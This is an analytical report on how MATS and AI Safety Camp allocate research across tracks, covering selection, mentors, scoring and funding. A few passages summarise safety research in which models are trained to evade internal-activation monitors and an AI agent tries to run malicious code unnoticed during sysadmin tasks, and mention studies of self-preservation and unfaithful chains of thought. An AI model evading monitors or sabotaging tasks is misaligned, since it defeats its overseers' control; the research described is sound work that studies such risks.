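Interpretability regained some of its share when MATS assigned fellows to mentors. The area had 28% of applicants and 18% of accepted mentors, but 23% of fellows, because its mentors averaged 2.6 fellows each. At the cohort's average of two, they would have had about 14 fellows instead of 18. MATS decided how many fellows each mentor got using the advisors' scores and recommendations. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from their earlier fellows and from MATS's research managers, who check in with fellows during the program. Established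 mentors with good records could therefore get larger streams, and several interpretability mentors had taught many fellows before.

When some mentors turned down places, MATS reallocated those places based on the other mentors' scores, the advisors' recommendations and how many fellows each mentor wanted. It also added a few mentors from a waiting list, but still ended up with 77 fellows instead of 80. All of this favoured areas whose mentors wanted large teams and disadvantaged governance, because its mentors averaged only 1.3 fellows each.

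Over the whole period, the research mix changed as follows:

| Area | Winter 2023-24 (63 fellows) | Summer 2024 target (about 90) | Winter 2024-25 (77 fellows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% | 23% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% | 31% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 17% | 22% |
| Governance | no mentors | not given | 10% |
| Agent foundations | 8% | not given | part of agency (13%) |

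Selection can account for all of the last drop in interpretability's share. If MATS had accepted the same share of applicants from every track in winter 2024-25, and mentors in each track had averaged the same number of fellows as they actually did, interpretability would have had about 35% of fellows, the same as the target for the previous summer. It had 23% instead because MATS accepted so few of the people who applied to that track. This time the number of interpretability fellows also fell, from 28 in winter 2023-24 to 18.

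The figures are too coarse to show whether agent foundations' share grew or shrank. Kidd's shares for winter 2023-24 add up to 90%, and some of the missing 10% must have been cooperative AI, since Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld both mentored on it. An agency track that winter would have had between 8% and 18% of fellows, so the later 13% could be a rise or a fall.

Some research on models' internals also continued under other names. MATS's papers from winter 2024-25 include two experiments on monitors that read a model's internal activity to detect bad behaviour. Rohan Gupta trained models to evade such monitors, and Max McGuinness found that models could learn to evade monitors that were not used in their training. Both projects could count as interpretability or as oversight and control. Other projects belonged more clearly to control. In one, four fellows and their colleagues gave an AI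 agent system administration tasks and had it try to run malicious code unnoticed. Their best safeguard, which had the agent redo suspicious steps and compared the results, cut the agent's success rate at running the code unnoticed from 58% to 7%.

### Who were the advisors?

When MATS described this process, it gave the advisors' fields and types of employer but not their names, because it had promised them anonymity and thought they would rate people more honestly without the risk of public pressure. MATS compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review at a journal, where readers rely on the editors, and MATS's staff and main funders played that role here.

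A commenter objected that this gave outsiders very little to check, since they could learn almost nothing about an advisor's judgement from knowing that the advisor had worked at a leading AI company or was interested in control. Naming the advisors would let people decide whom to trust and hold someone responsible for the result. If some advisors refused, MATS could name only those who agreed, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did. The commenter also disputed the comparison with journals, arguing that anonymous review is fairly recent in the history of science and doesn't have a great record.

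The commenter had a good point. MATS had presented its "chain of trust" as something funders and collaborators could rely on, which was difficult while the names of the people at the start of it were secret. MATS agreed that a list of names without ratings might be enough, and later published ten of the twelve names. They included Nanda and Sharkey from interpretability, Shlegeris and Perez from oversight and control, Hobbhahn from evaluations, and Lewis Hammond from cooperative AI. The other two people had asked MATS not to name them.

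Some of the advisors were also mentors. MATS said it ignored advisors' ratings of themselves, and both Nanda and Shlegeris wrote papers with fellows from that winter. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people best able to judge an agenda usually work on it, but it meant some advisors were scoring colleagues and possible competitors for the same 80 places. MATS asked advisors to declare conflicts, but outsiders can't check how well that worked without seeing the scores.

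For summer 2025, MATS kept the ten named advisors and added five. Three of the new advisors, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Oesterheld and Clifton, work on agent foundations or cooperative AI, the areas the earlier panel had covered least.

### The search for governance mentors

MATS had to find willing mentors before it could expand governance, whereas it could cut interpretability by turning people away. In winter 2022-23 it supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, but neither took fellows beyond the training phase. For summer 2023 it approached seven hand-picked governance and strategy researchers, and one was interested. It tried again for winter 2023-24, but that cohort had no governance mentors.

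MATS widened its search for the next two cohorts, writing to 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security and asking them to pass the message on. Seven more people expressed interest. They may have come through the researchers' contacts, so these figures don't give a response rate. By the time Kidd reported them, the summer 2024 cohort had four governance mentors, or six counting two who worked mainly on value alignment.

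Kidd suggested two reasons for the shortage. Several policy fellowships, including those at the research organisations RAND and GovAI, were already using much of the available talent. Governance researchers might also hesitate to be associated with a program with "alignment" in its name and close ties to the community around LessWrong. MATS was considering ways to support people who wanted to keep their distance from that community.

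In November 2023 Kidd recommended Astra to applicants interested in governance, because Ngo and Kokotajlo were mentoring there. This supports the idea that other programs were competing for mentors, since some governance researchers were willing to mentor, but not at MATS.

### Should MATS have copied ERA?

Akash, the policy researcher who had criticised MATS's mix, thought MATS could have done much more. The argument began with a survey in which fellows' three favourite organisations were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Kidd attributed this to the cohort's subjects, since some of the world's leading interpretability and oversight teams worked at those companies. Akash replied that people could also have chosen those subjects because they wanted to work there.

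To show that a program could choose differently, Akash pointed to ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, for short research projects on AI safety and governance. Two-thirds of its fellows were going to work on governance or technical governance, which deals with the technical questions that policy depends on, such as how to secure a data centre. Akash also thought policy work was much more neglected. AI companies were popular, could pay well and could hire good people without MATS's help, while governments found hiring harder. If free to choose, Akash would have added many governance mentors and moved MATS close to ERA's balance, but admitted that working in policy might bias this view.

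ERA did roughly what Akash expected. Its *Our Fellows* page, which appears to show the 2024 cohort, lists 20 of 28 fellows (71%) in the two governance tracks. Its *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* page lists 21 of 30 (70%) in those tracks.

ERA's tracks differ from MATS's, however. ERA's technical governance fellows included Nathalie Maria Kirch, who asked whether different attacks on language models exploit the same mechanisms, and Allison Huang, who tested how well language models resist persuasive text. A year later May Dixit, also in technical governance, studied a model trained to show self-preservation. MATS would probably have counted all three under its technical tracks. Without technical governance, ERA's governance share was 32% in the earlier cohort and 40% in the later one. Those shares are still three or four times the 10% that MATS reached in winter 2024-25, but some of the gap Akash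 saw comes from how the two programs label research.

Kidd replied mainly that MATS had too few strong governance mentors. It had enough money for the summer and would increase governance in the winter if more came forward. If ERA closed, MATS would try to take on many of its governance mentors. Kidd also argued that tests and demonstrations of dangerous abilities already helped policymakers, and questioned whether there were enough policy jobs for people better suited to experiments.

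The figures for 2023 support Kidd's explanation, because MATS could hardly run governance streams with one interested mentor. The explanation fits less well by autumn 2024, when 15 governance researchers applied to mentor and MATS accepted six. Some of the other nine may have had low scores. But by then as many researchers were applying to mentor in governance as in agency, and MATS accepted both groups at the same rate, so governance was limited by MATS's own choices as well as by the supply of mentors.

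Even so, MATS could not have matched ERA's two-thirds governance share that winter by accepting all fifteen governance mentors. With 1.3 fellows each, they would have supervised about 20 people, roughly a quarter of the cohort. Each mentor would have had to take more than three fellows to reach two-thirds.

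## MATS in 2025 and 2026: larger cohorts, new tracks and central selection

Oversight and control was MATS's largest track in both winter 2024-25 and summer 2025 (8.0). The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. Winter 2026 (9.0) had 87 fellows, and MATS then planned for about 120 in summer 2026 (10.0). During these two years MATS also redrew its tracks, started screening applications centrally and dropped "Theory" from its name.

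### What the posters show

The posters that fellows present at the end of each program are the best evidence of the research mix in summer 2025 and winter 2026. MATS (2025) lists the summer posters with their authors and tracks, and MATS (2026) gives the number of winter posters in each track.

| Track | Summer 2025 posters (71) | People named on them (88) | Winter 2026 posters (54) |
|---|---|---|---|
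| Oversight and control | 21 (30%) | 30 (34%) | 13 (24%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (20%) | 17 (19%) | 6 (11%) |
| Interpretability | 11 (15%) | 16 (18%) | 17 (31%) |
| Agency | 9 (13%) | 9 (10%) | 6 (11%) |
| Governance | 8 (11%) | 8 (9%) | 8 (15%) |
| Security | 8 (11%) | 8 (9%) | 4 (7%) |

The posters are labelled by project, while the winter 2024-25 figures went by mentor. Joe Benton's fellows, for instance, had posters under evaluations, interpretability, and oversight and control. The column of names is the closest match to the earlier counts of fellows. By that count, interpretability fell further, from 23% to 18%, and oversight and control rose from 31% to 34%. These are differences of a few people, and ten of the 98 fellows aren't on the list, so the mix may hardly have changed apart from the new security track.

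The winter changes were larger, with interpretability's share of posters doubling and evaluations' share falling by almost half. But there were only 54 posters, so each one makes up nearly two percentage points. One mentor can also account for several posters, as Neel Nanda did for four of the eleven on interpretability in summer 2025. If the posters were independent, chance alone would produce a change as large as interpretability's about one time in thirty. Across six tracks, one change of that size isn't very surprising.

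A bigger problem is that MATS may have labelled similar work differently in the two cohorts. Many projects in both were about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading this text, which works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. At least six posters in summer 2025 examined whether it does: three under oversight and control, two under evaluations and one under interpretability. Luke Marks and Jacob Drori, for example, found that training a model only on its final outputs can still make its chain of thought less revealing, and MATS put their poster under oversight and control. MATS began its description of the winter 2026 interpretability posters with several teams studying whether the chain of thought can be trusted. If MATS had counted all six summer posters as interpretability, the category's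 share that summer would have been 23%, and nearly half of the later rise would disappear.

Interpretability had also become a broader label. According to MATS, Nanda's approach for summer 2026 was to pick problems that matter for safety and use whatever method suits them, such as studying a model's internals or just reading and editing its chain of thought. A project labelled interpretability in 2026 may therefore have little in common with the mechanistic work that MATS decided to reduce in 2024.

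The shares are steadier when tracks are combined. Interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control together made up 65% of posters in summer 2025 and 67% in winter 2026, while agency and governance together made up 24% and then 26%. The posters are good evidence that about two-thirds of MATS's research was in the first three areas, but weak evidence of how it was divided among them.

### The agency posters

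Each of the nine agency posters in summer 2025 had a single author, and readers can use the abstracts to separate agent foundations from the track's other subjects.

Three projects are clearly agent foundations. Su Lee, working with Richard Ngo, proposed mathematical foundations for a theory of agency that would hold at any scale, for groups as well as individuals. Sandy Tanwisuth, also with Ngo, studied what an agent loses when it simplifies its picture of the world. The usual simplifications discard how much better the best action is than the alternatives, which an agent needs to know to decide when to hold back. Tom Ringstrom, with Michael Dennis, showed how a planning agent could follow decision rules other than maximising expected value.

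Two more projects are theoretical but harder to classify. Manfred Diaz, also with Dennis, analysed what goes wrong when a system learns from a designer's immediate preferences and these conflict with the designer's long-term ones. This work is closer to value learning. Charlie Westphal used information theory to study how well neural networks generalise, which is more a question about networks than about agents.

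The other four study language models. Tim Chan's project is closest to agent foundations, because it tested how well models that can't communicate predict each other's choices. Some theorists think agents good enough at this could cooperate without any contact, which they call acausal trade. Joie Zhang set out to measure how stronger models persuade weaker ones to make bad moves in negotiations. Daniel Zhu found that several models writing code together can produce less ethical solutions than a single model whose work has similar business value. Elyas Obbad looked for more robust ways to stop models from producing undesirable outputs. Zhu's and Obbad's posters would have fitted equally well under evaluations or oversight and control.

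Between three and five of the 88 people named on the summer posters worked on agent foundations. Ryan Kidd had put the share at 8% of fellows in winter 2023-24, or about five people. The cohort had grown by more than half since then, but the number working on agent foundations had probably not grown.

The six agency posters from winter 2026 were more theoretical, judging by the five that MATS describes. One showed that successive versions of the same agent can get stuck in a pattern of distrusting and punishing each other. Another derived lower bounds on what a system must know about the real world before anyone can guarantee that it is safe. Both are agent foundations work. A third developed a geometric way to compare sequential computations, and a fourth argued that a brain-like AI could still be misaligned even if it had the right built-in drives. Only one dealt with language models, using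 a kind of probabilistic graph to find contradictions in their chains of thought. Agent foundations therefore accounted for two to five of the 54 posters, or 4% to 9%, compared with 4% to 7% the previous summer.

### Seven new tracks

Summer 2026 was to be MATS's largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The job listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* gives the cohort's five tracks as empirical, theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, and compute governance. The empirical track absorbed interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control, and "theory" replaced "agency".

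MATS changed its tracks again for MATS 11.0, a ten-week program from September 28 to December 4, 2026. This was its first autumn cohort and part of a move to three cohorts a year. According to MATS, there were seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy and Forecasting, Policy and Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding and Field-Building, the last two of which were new.

The two additions cover work that did not fit the older categories. One biosecurity stream studies physical defences against engineered pathogens, such as shelters and stockpiles of protective equipment. Another uses mathematical models to compare how valuable different pandemic measures would be if AI made biological attacks easier. Fellows in Founding and Field-Building launch organisations and programs, and many may do no research. Anyone calculating a later cohort's research mix will have to decide whether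 to include these fellows.

MATS lists the streams in each of the same seven tracks for winter 2027:

| Track | Streams | Of these, in no other track |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 34 | 21 |
| Policy and Governance | 11 | 8 |
| Biosecurity | 9 | 2 |
| Theory | 6 | 2 |
| Founding and Field-Building | 6 | 3 |
| Strategy and Forecasting | 4 | 1 |
| Systems Security | 4 | 2 |

Counting each stream once, there are 56, and 61% of them are at least partly empirical. Seven of the nine streams in biosecurity, a new subject, are also listed under Empirical, which means much of the biosecurity work still involves machine-learning experiments. Policy and Governance may have grown modestly, with 20% of the streams compared with 16% of mentors in winter 2024-25, but the two shares aren't directly comparable because streams vary greatly in size. The stream run by Anthropic's researchers, for example, pools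 many mentors.

MATS doesn't seem to have published the summer 2026 cohort's research by track, and the autumn cohort has just finished. The winter 2027 program starts on January 19, and applications for summer 2027 open on December 17.

### The case for theory

Fellows in the MATS Theory track rely mainly on reasoning and proof. MATS justifies the track by arguing that some of the hardest problems in alignment may not be solvable with experiments alone. Its examples include what agency is, when one system should trust another and how cognition is structured. MATS doesn't expect scaling up current empirical methods to settle such questions, and it thinks mathematical and philosophical foundations will matter a great deal once AI systems are far more capable.

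The argument depends on how far experimental results carry over to later systems. An experiment shows how a current model behaves, and researchers need further reason to believe that a much more capable successor would behave the same way. A proof about every agent that meets certain conditions would cover any successor that met them. But real systems may not meet them, and finding out usually takes experiments. This was roughly Kidd's reason in 2023 for preferring projects that "touch reality". The case for the track is a good reason to fund some theory alongside experiments, but it doesn't establish how much. MATS now puts the case slightly more cautiously. In May 2026 it wrote that the hardest problems "require" foundational thinking, and in a later version it wrote that they "may require" it.

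The later version describes eight streams, only two of them in agent foundations. In one, Abram Demski asks when a learning process with limited reasoning power should come to trust another, to clarify when people would be justified in trusting AI. Demski wants fellows with both philosophical and mathematical skill, and warns that someone with only one would struggle. In the other, Ngo is looking for a theory of intelligence that can describe agents that model, threaten or merge with each other.

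Three of the remaining streams study neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit, is looking for a systematic way to explain the networks' behaviour mathematically. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai study how networks represent beliefs as geometric patterns in their internal activity. Andrew Saxe and Nischal Mainali build simplified models of learning to explain problems such as reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise study when an AI system can prove that its outputs are correct, and their papers often include both a theorem and an experiment. Patrick Butlin's fellows work on whether AI systems could have moral status. Fellows in the last stream try to make models better at questions whose answers can't be checked.

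Theory can't be compared directly with agency because the two categories cover different work. Theory includes work on neural networks that would probably have counted as interpretability in 2024, and experiments on how language models negotiate now fit better under Empirical.

Agent foundations makes up even less of the winter 2027 list, with one stream (Ngo's) out of 56. Demski's stream, the only one that MATS explicitly calls agent foundations, isn't on the list. In winter 2022-23, five of the 18 mentors worked on agent foundations. Counting mentors instead of streams would make the present share smaller still, because the largest streams have many mentors each.

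### The Residency and the new name

Theory work also tends to take longer than ten weeks. MATS expects many Theory fellows to keep refining their results after the program, and some will have an extension of up to a year to do so. In August 2026, it opened applications for the MATS Residency, which supports experienced researchers for 6 to 24 months.

MATS will take up to 30 residents a year in three tracks. Bridge is for established researchers from neighbouring fields, such as policy researchers or machine learning professors, who want to move into AI safety. Anchor offers a two-year staff position to people who want to develop their own research agenda without doing a PhD or a postdoc. Incubation is for people starting a new agenda or organisation.

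The Residency could suit theorists well. MATS wants residents to take calculated risks without worrying about unconventional outcomes, and it values the quality of a person's work over formal publications. That would remove some of the pressure to run quick, publishable experiments that fellows had faced in 2023. But MATS's example problems are overseeing systems whose work humans can't fully review, building evaluations and safety cases, and making multi-agent systems safe, none of which is specifically agent foundations. The first residents won't start until early 2027. The Residency is also closed to people new to research, so a philosopher or biologist would need a substantial body of work to get in.

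MATS changed its full name at about the same time as its tracks. It still called itself the Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars program when it published the summer 2025 posters, but by May 2026 the letters stood for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Kidd now uses the new name when he describes his job as chief executive, and it also appears in the Alignment Forum's *SERI MATS* entry.

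MATS doesn't seem to have explained the name change publicly. "Security" matches the track added in summer 2025, and "transparency" could refer to interpretability or to checking what AI companies do. The removal of "Theory" is weak evidence that theory lost places. It fits the program's long shift towards experiments, but MATS gave theory its own track in the same period, and the share of posters on agency was nearly the same in summer 2025 and winter 2026.

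### Coding tests and application scores

A selection process that rewards programming skill could keep out mathematicians and philosophers whom some mentors would have wanted, even if selection has little effect on which subjects a cohort studies. In winter 2023-24, 40% of the people MATS accepted had a perfect score on its programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. Perfect scorers were nearly four times as likely to get in as anyone else, although they may also have been stronger in other ways.

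MATS now uses coding tests mainly for one track. According to MATS, everyone who applied for winter 2027 took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Empirical track applicants who passed the first stage then took one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, with three to five hours for the coding part. Applicants to the other tracks went straight to choosing streams. Mentors then ranked their applicants, and MATS matched mentors with applicants using both groups' rankings.

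Machine-learning skills matter most in the Empirical track, which includes most of the streams. MATS describes it as the track for people whose main tool is machine-learning engineering, and gives education and seniority less weight there than in other tracks.

The most detailed source on the scoring is an unsigned analysis of MATS data (2026), a set of 31 short statistical studies dated May 10. It appears to use MATS's internal records from summer 2024 to summer 2026 and was meant to help design selection for the autumn. It needs careful handling because some of its conclusions contradict its own figures. For example, *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants at the bachelor's level, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%.

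According to the analysis, summer 2026 was the first cohort with a central review of applications. In most earlier cohorts each stream had reviewed its own. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and then graded the rest, and about 600 went on to apply to streams. MATS made about 120 offers. For the empirical track, the score that decided who advanced was:

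score = 0.50 × relevance × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical skill score was in turn 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Research experience scored 1.0 for relevance if it was directly related to the applicant's chosen streams, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it was distant.

Suppose a physicist with distant experience gets 9 out of 10 for research skill, 10 for mathematics, 5 for software engineering and 3 for machine-learning engineering. A machine-learning engineer with directly relevant experience gets 6 for research skill, 5 for mathematics and 9 for both kinds of engineering. Both get 8 for soft skills. The engineer scores 7.1 and the physicist 5.7. Without the discount for distant experience, the physicist would have scored 7.5 and ranked above the engineer.

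*A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, another part of the analysis, tested other discounts for distant experience and found that they hardly improved predictions of which applicants the streams would rank. The discount therefore matches mentors' preferences reasonably well. But mentors might also undervalue distant experience, so this doesn't show that people with such experience do worse research.

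The weight on machine-learning engineering had less support. Among 480 applicants to empirical streams, those with higher ratings for it were no more likely to be ranked, after accounting for their other ratings. Mathematics mattered about three times as much as the formula assumed. These estimates are rough because only 65 of the 480 were ranked, and people who are good at one technical skill are often good at the others. But they suggest that the central score favoured machine-learning engineers more than the mentors did.

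*Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that mentors in interpretability streams put most weight on mathematics and relevant research skill, while those in control and oversight streams preferred software engineering and soft skills. A single selection formula will therefore suit some research areas better than others.

### Did the coding test pick better fellows?

*C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, with whether they were admitted and how their mentors rated them during the program. For the two earlier cohorts, it uses whether applicants met a certain standard as a rough proxy for admission.

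| Cohort | Chance that an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 (7.0) | 71% | -0.11 |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 70% | -0.18 |
| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 78% | 0.02 |

The middle column would show 50% if test scores were unrelated to admission. High scorers were clearly more likely to get in, but their mentors didn't rate them any higher. The analysis concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight.

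The evidence against the test is weaker than it looks, because mentors rated only people who got in, and those admitted with poor coding scores had usually impressed MATS in another way. This selection effect could hide any benefit of coding ability to fellows' research. Each correlation also comes from only 57 to 71 fellows, so a modest benefit in any one cohort would be hard to detect. Still, small differences in coding scores among the people MATS admits are a poor guide to who will do well. High scorers also tended to get slightly lower ratings for commitment to MATS's mission, which the same selection effect could explain.

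MATS had already replaced the standard test with its own version for summer 2026, and it kept a coding assessment for winter 2027. Such a test can still screen out applicants who would struggle in an empirical stream because they can't run experiments, even if it can't rank the rest.

### The invitation to people without machine-learning experience

While using these scores, MATS invited applications from technical researchers who had no machine-learning experience but could show strong reasoning and research potential. It did so in its autumn 2026 call and again for winter 2027. It also advertised outside the usual AI safety forums. MATS's *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026) went to a mailing list for discrete mathematics.

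By contrast, MATS's general advice to applicants is to improve their machine-learning and software engineering skills, attend technical boot camps and practise coding problems for streams that test them. This advice is compatible with the invitation to outsiders if they are expected to learn some machine learning first, or to apply to tracks that don't test it. The two are harder to reconcile in the Empirical track if MATS still discounts distant experience as heavily as it apparently did in summer 2026. MATS hasn't published acceptance rates by training background, which would show whether the invitation has worked.

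Applicants with low central scores could still advance. In summer 2026, MATS advanced 14 people because of strong coding results even though their applications had not scored well enough. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. Another 14 trainees had failed the central review, but about eight of them were ranked, mostly through a separate selection process that Nanda runs.

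The Theory track may offer outsiders another way to enter the field. MATS reports that strong candidates have come from mathematics, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory, and it values proven ability to do formal work more than background. A mathematician could apparently apply through Theory to streams also listed under Empirical and skip MATS's central coding test, though the mentors could set one of their own.

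## AI Safety Camp: a program whose mix follows the projects people propose

A mathematician a year into a PhD could propose a mathematical problem as an AI Safety Camp project and recruit a team for it, whereas at MATS a mathematician can work on such a problem only if a mentor wants that kind of help. For the 2025 edition, AI Safety Camp also accepted project leads who had completed a research program such as PIBBSS, MATS or an earlier camp, and it would consider other research experience.

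AI Safety Camp doesn't require a research record from people leading projects to stop harmful AI. For 2026, it wanted them to have overseen similar work, or to have a solid plan for recruiting people who had. For example, someone hoping to organise tech workers needed experience organising them.

Linda Linsefors, who started the camp and helped run it until 2025, accepted any project that had a reasonable plan, wasn't too likely to do harm, and could make a difference under some consistent set of assumptions. Linsefors discussed those assumptions with every project lead but didn't insist on agreeing with them, reasoning that the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet. MATS, by contrast, asked a panel of experts which mentors were best.

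This low bar gives the camp a much larger pool of leads than MATS has of mentors. It also means inexperienced people often lead other inexperienced people. Linsefors responded that leading is easier than mentoring because a lead only has to plan one project and work on it with the team. In 2024, the camp also gave each team a coordinator to schedule meetings and check on tasks. The skills sought for projects that year included photography, marketing and law as well as coding and mathematics.

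Team members worked at least five hours a week in 2024 and ten in 2025, so people with jobs could take part. People can apply to several projects but join only one, because those who joined two usually dropped one.

In December 2024, AI Safety Camp estimated that it could run 25 projects in the next edition for about $61,000, all of it for two organisers' salaries. This works out to about $2,440 per project, well under half of what one MATS fellow will receive each month in winter 2027. A version with 40 projects and stipends would have needed $300,000 in donations. The smaller budget lets the camp host many projects that will probably fail.

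### What people proposed

The posts indexed in LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* show that earlier editions covered varied topics. A 2021 team studied how to prevent the overuse of shared resources. In 2022, one team searched the biological literature for theories of why living things develop separate modules, and another applied memetics, the study of how ideas spread, to alignment. The 2023 teams worked on soft optimisation (limiting how hard a system pursues its objective, in case the objective is wrong), policy proposals for high-risk AI, and stories about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Robert Kralisch, later an organiser, led a team that year on AI designs that would be interpretable from the start.

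The table counts the projects that people could apply to join in the next three editions.

| Category | 2024 (9th) | 2025 (10th) | 2026 (11th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or pause AI | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Governance | 2 | no category | 5 |
| Evaluating risks | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | 4 | 3 | in the last row |
| Everything else | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| All | 29 | 32 | 27 |

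The 2025 column follows AI Safety Camp's headings. Its last row combines three projects on jailbreaks and misuse, five on training aligned or helpful AIs, and six the camp labelled "Other". For 2024 the camp separated only the first four projects from the other 25, so the rest of that column is a judgement based on titles. Two of the six interpretability projects, on toy models of agents and on the trajectories of language models, could belong elsewhere. For 2026 the first three rows follow the groups on AI Safety Camp's home page, which advertised 27 public projects. The other rows sort projects by subject.

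Projects to stop or pause AI made up about 15% of each edition. Governance's share seems to have grown, but partly because the labels changed. The 2025 stop-or-pause group included a course on AI policy and a paper on limiting large training runs, which would both have fitted the 2026 governance group. A project on legal rights for AI systems was listed under "Other". Counting all three, stop-or-pause and governance projects together made up six of 29 projects in 2024 (21%), six of 32 in 2025 (19%) and nine of 27 in 2026 (33%). The apparent decline in interpretability is less certain, since it involves only a few projects and depends on how one sorts the 2024 list.

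Agent foundations made up 9% of the camp's projects in 2025. At MATS that summer, between 3% and 6% of the people named on posters worked on it, though this share counts people rather than projects. Abram Demski's project at the camp studied when an agent that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve its safety-relevant properties. He later took the same interest in trust to MATS. Of the other two agent foundations projects, one tried to design the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of growing them through training, and the other extended a mathematical theory of cause and effect.

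The mix also depends on who comes back to lead projects. Sohaib Imran and Anton Zheltoukhov were on Kralisch's team in 2023, and both led projects on evaluating risks in 2025. Manuela García Toro, whom AI Safety Camp lists on the 2025 team for a project on expanding the campaign group PauseAI, led a governance project in 2026. Groundless Alignment, a group that does conceptual research, ran three projects in the 2026 edition. The camp can recruit project leads from its own participants, whereas MATS spent years trying to persuade governance researchers to mentor.

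### Projects that a machine-learning program would probably not host

The 2023 project on policy proposals for high-risk AI grew into AI Standards Lab, which has contributed to technical standards for the European Union. It later received about $594,000 in grants, including $200,000 from Open Philanthropy. Ariel Gil, who works there, believes the EU standards would have been much weaker without the lab. Gil is an insider, but the grants suggest that several funders also valued the work.

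The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $305,000 to a project from the camp's seventh edition on why artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be inherently unsafe. AGI here means AI that can learn and act fully on its own. The argument came from Forrest Landry, an independent thinker, and in 2025 the camp hosted an attempt to turn a version of it into a mathematical proof. Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organisers, led the team, working with the researcher Anders Sandberg. One critic, who admitted to not understanding Landry's work, put the chance that it was crankery at over 90%. Ellen replied that even a 5% chance of its being right would matter, because if it was right, alignment research couldn't succeed.

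These two projects received about 65% of the $1.4 million in follow-on grants that the camp had recorded by December 2024. More than half of their money came from one funder, so the figure is weak evidence of what most funders wanted. But the grants do show that proposals from outside machine learning could attract substantial funding once a team had produced something.

Other unusual projects had smaller results. A 2024 team studied whether messages from constituents influence members of the US Congress and published its findings that March as *Talking to Congress*. An earlier project produced *The Treacherous Turn*, a tabletop role-playing game about an AI takeover.

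### How stopping AI became a category

Ellen, who co-founded the camp, concluded over about three years that nobody can make AGI safe, and then wanted to organise only projects aimed at stopping AI progress. Linsefors thought alignment was probably possible but would need more time, so she welcomed projects to slow AI down as long as they didn't have serious side effects. The two split the camp into separate streams, and each could accept projects without the other's approval.

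Ellen's stream was first called "AI non-safety", then "To not build uncontrollable AI" by the 2024 edition, and "Stop/Pause AI" in 2025. Its projects changed too. The 2024 projects included a legal effort against AI companies' use of other people's data and an information project for "the refined luddite". In 2025, two of the five projects were for PauseAI, which wants a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI, and another was a video campaign meant to reach a million people a week.

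Two of those five projects, the video campaign and the paper on limiting training runs, still needed a lead when the camp advertised them, which suggests that Ellen wanted more projects of this kind than people were proposing. After Linsefors returned to research, AI Safety Camp told donors that Ellen was incubating more stop-or-pause projects and expected their number to double to ten. The 2026 home page listed four, and the camp's announcement included a fifth, for the activist group Stop AI, which was looking for people to organise nonviolent resistance.

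In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI* (2024), Ellen also set selection criteria, asking for well-defined projects that would robustly help to pause or stop AI and take other communities' concerns into account. Ellen hoped for an alliance that included workers, consumer groups and environmentalists. The 2026 projects show the same interest in people outside AI safety. One team would contact artists, teachers and religious leaders campaigning against the harms of AI, hoping to bring them together.

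Governance teams also looked beyond the AI safety community. The lead of a project on consumer pressure against AI companies barred rationalists and transhumanists, who have long been well represented in AI safety. Another team studied how to build public movements for responsible AI. One of its members, Erik Leklem, told AI Safety Camp that the program was a big part of his decision to move into AI safety from a US government career in national security.

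Linsefors remained responsible for the technical projects until Kralisch took over for 2026. That year, 18 of the 27 projects were still outside the stop-or-pause and governance groups, down from 26 of 32 in 2025 if the policy projects are left out. Ellen's change of view gave the camp a new category, but most projects still assumed that research could make AI safer.

### The funding crisis of 2024

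On January 24, 2024, Linsefors and Ellen warned in a post that the camp's ninth edition might be the last. It had 130 participants and 26 projects, and the two organisers were running it without pay, which they couldn't afford to do again. They had about $7,000 in pledges on the crowdfunding site Manifund and needed another $21,000 there, or the donors would get their money back. A budget version of the next edition would cost $58,000, nearly all of it for the organisers' salaries.

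Oliver Habryka, who had evaluated an earlier application for the Long-Term Future Fund, explained in the discussion why the fund had rejected it. Habryka had assessed the research leads for what was probably the 2023 edition, found almost none of the projects exciting, and thought the leads were much worse than in earlier years. Habryka considered funding only the promising teams, but recommended funding none because there were so few. Habryka still thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps.

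Another commenter thought there was at least a 30% chance that funders had good reason not to fund the camp. The commenter argued that the camp was unlikely to attract the best people because MATS had become more prestigious, and pointed out that only two papers in the organisers' list of papers from camp projects dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a workshop. The commenter also questioned whether Ellen, who had shared work that many readers considered crankery, could tell good research from bad.

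Linsefors agreed that the camp had less talented participants on average than MATS, but said this was deliberate, because the camp existed to give many people a first chance, including some whose talent MATS didn't yet recognise. Some participants later got into MATS. Ellen added that papers were a poor measure of a program that didn't ask beginners to aim for publication.

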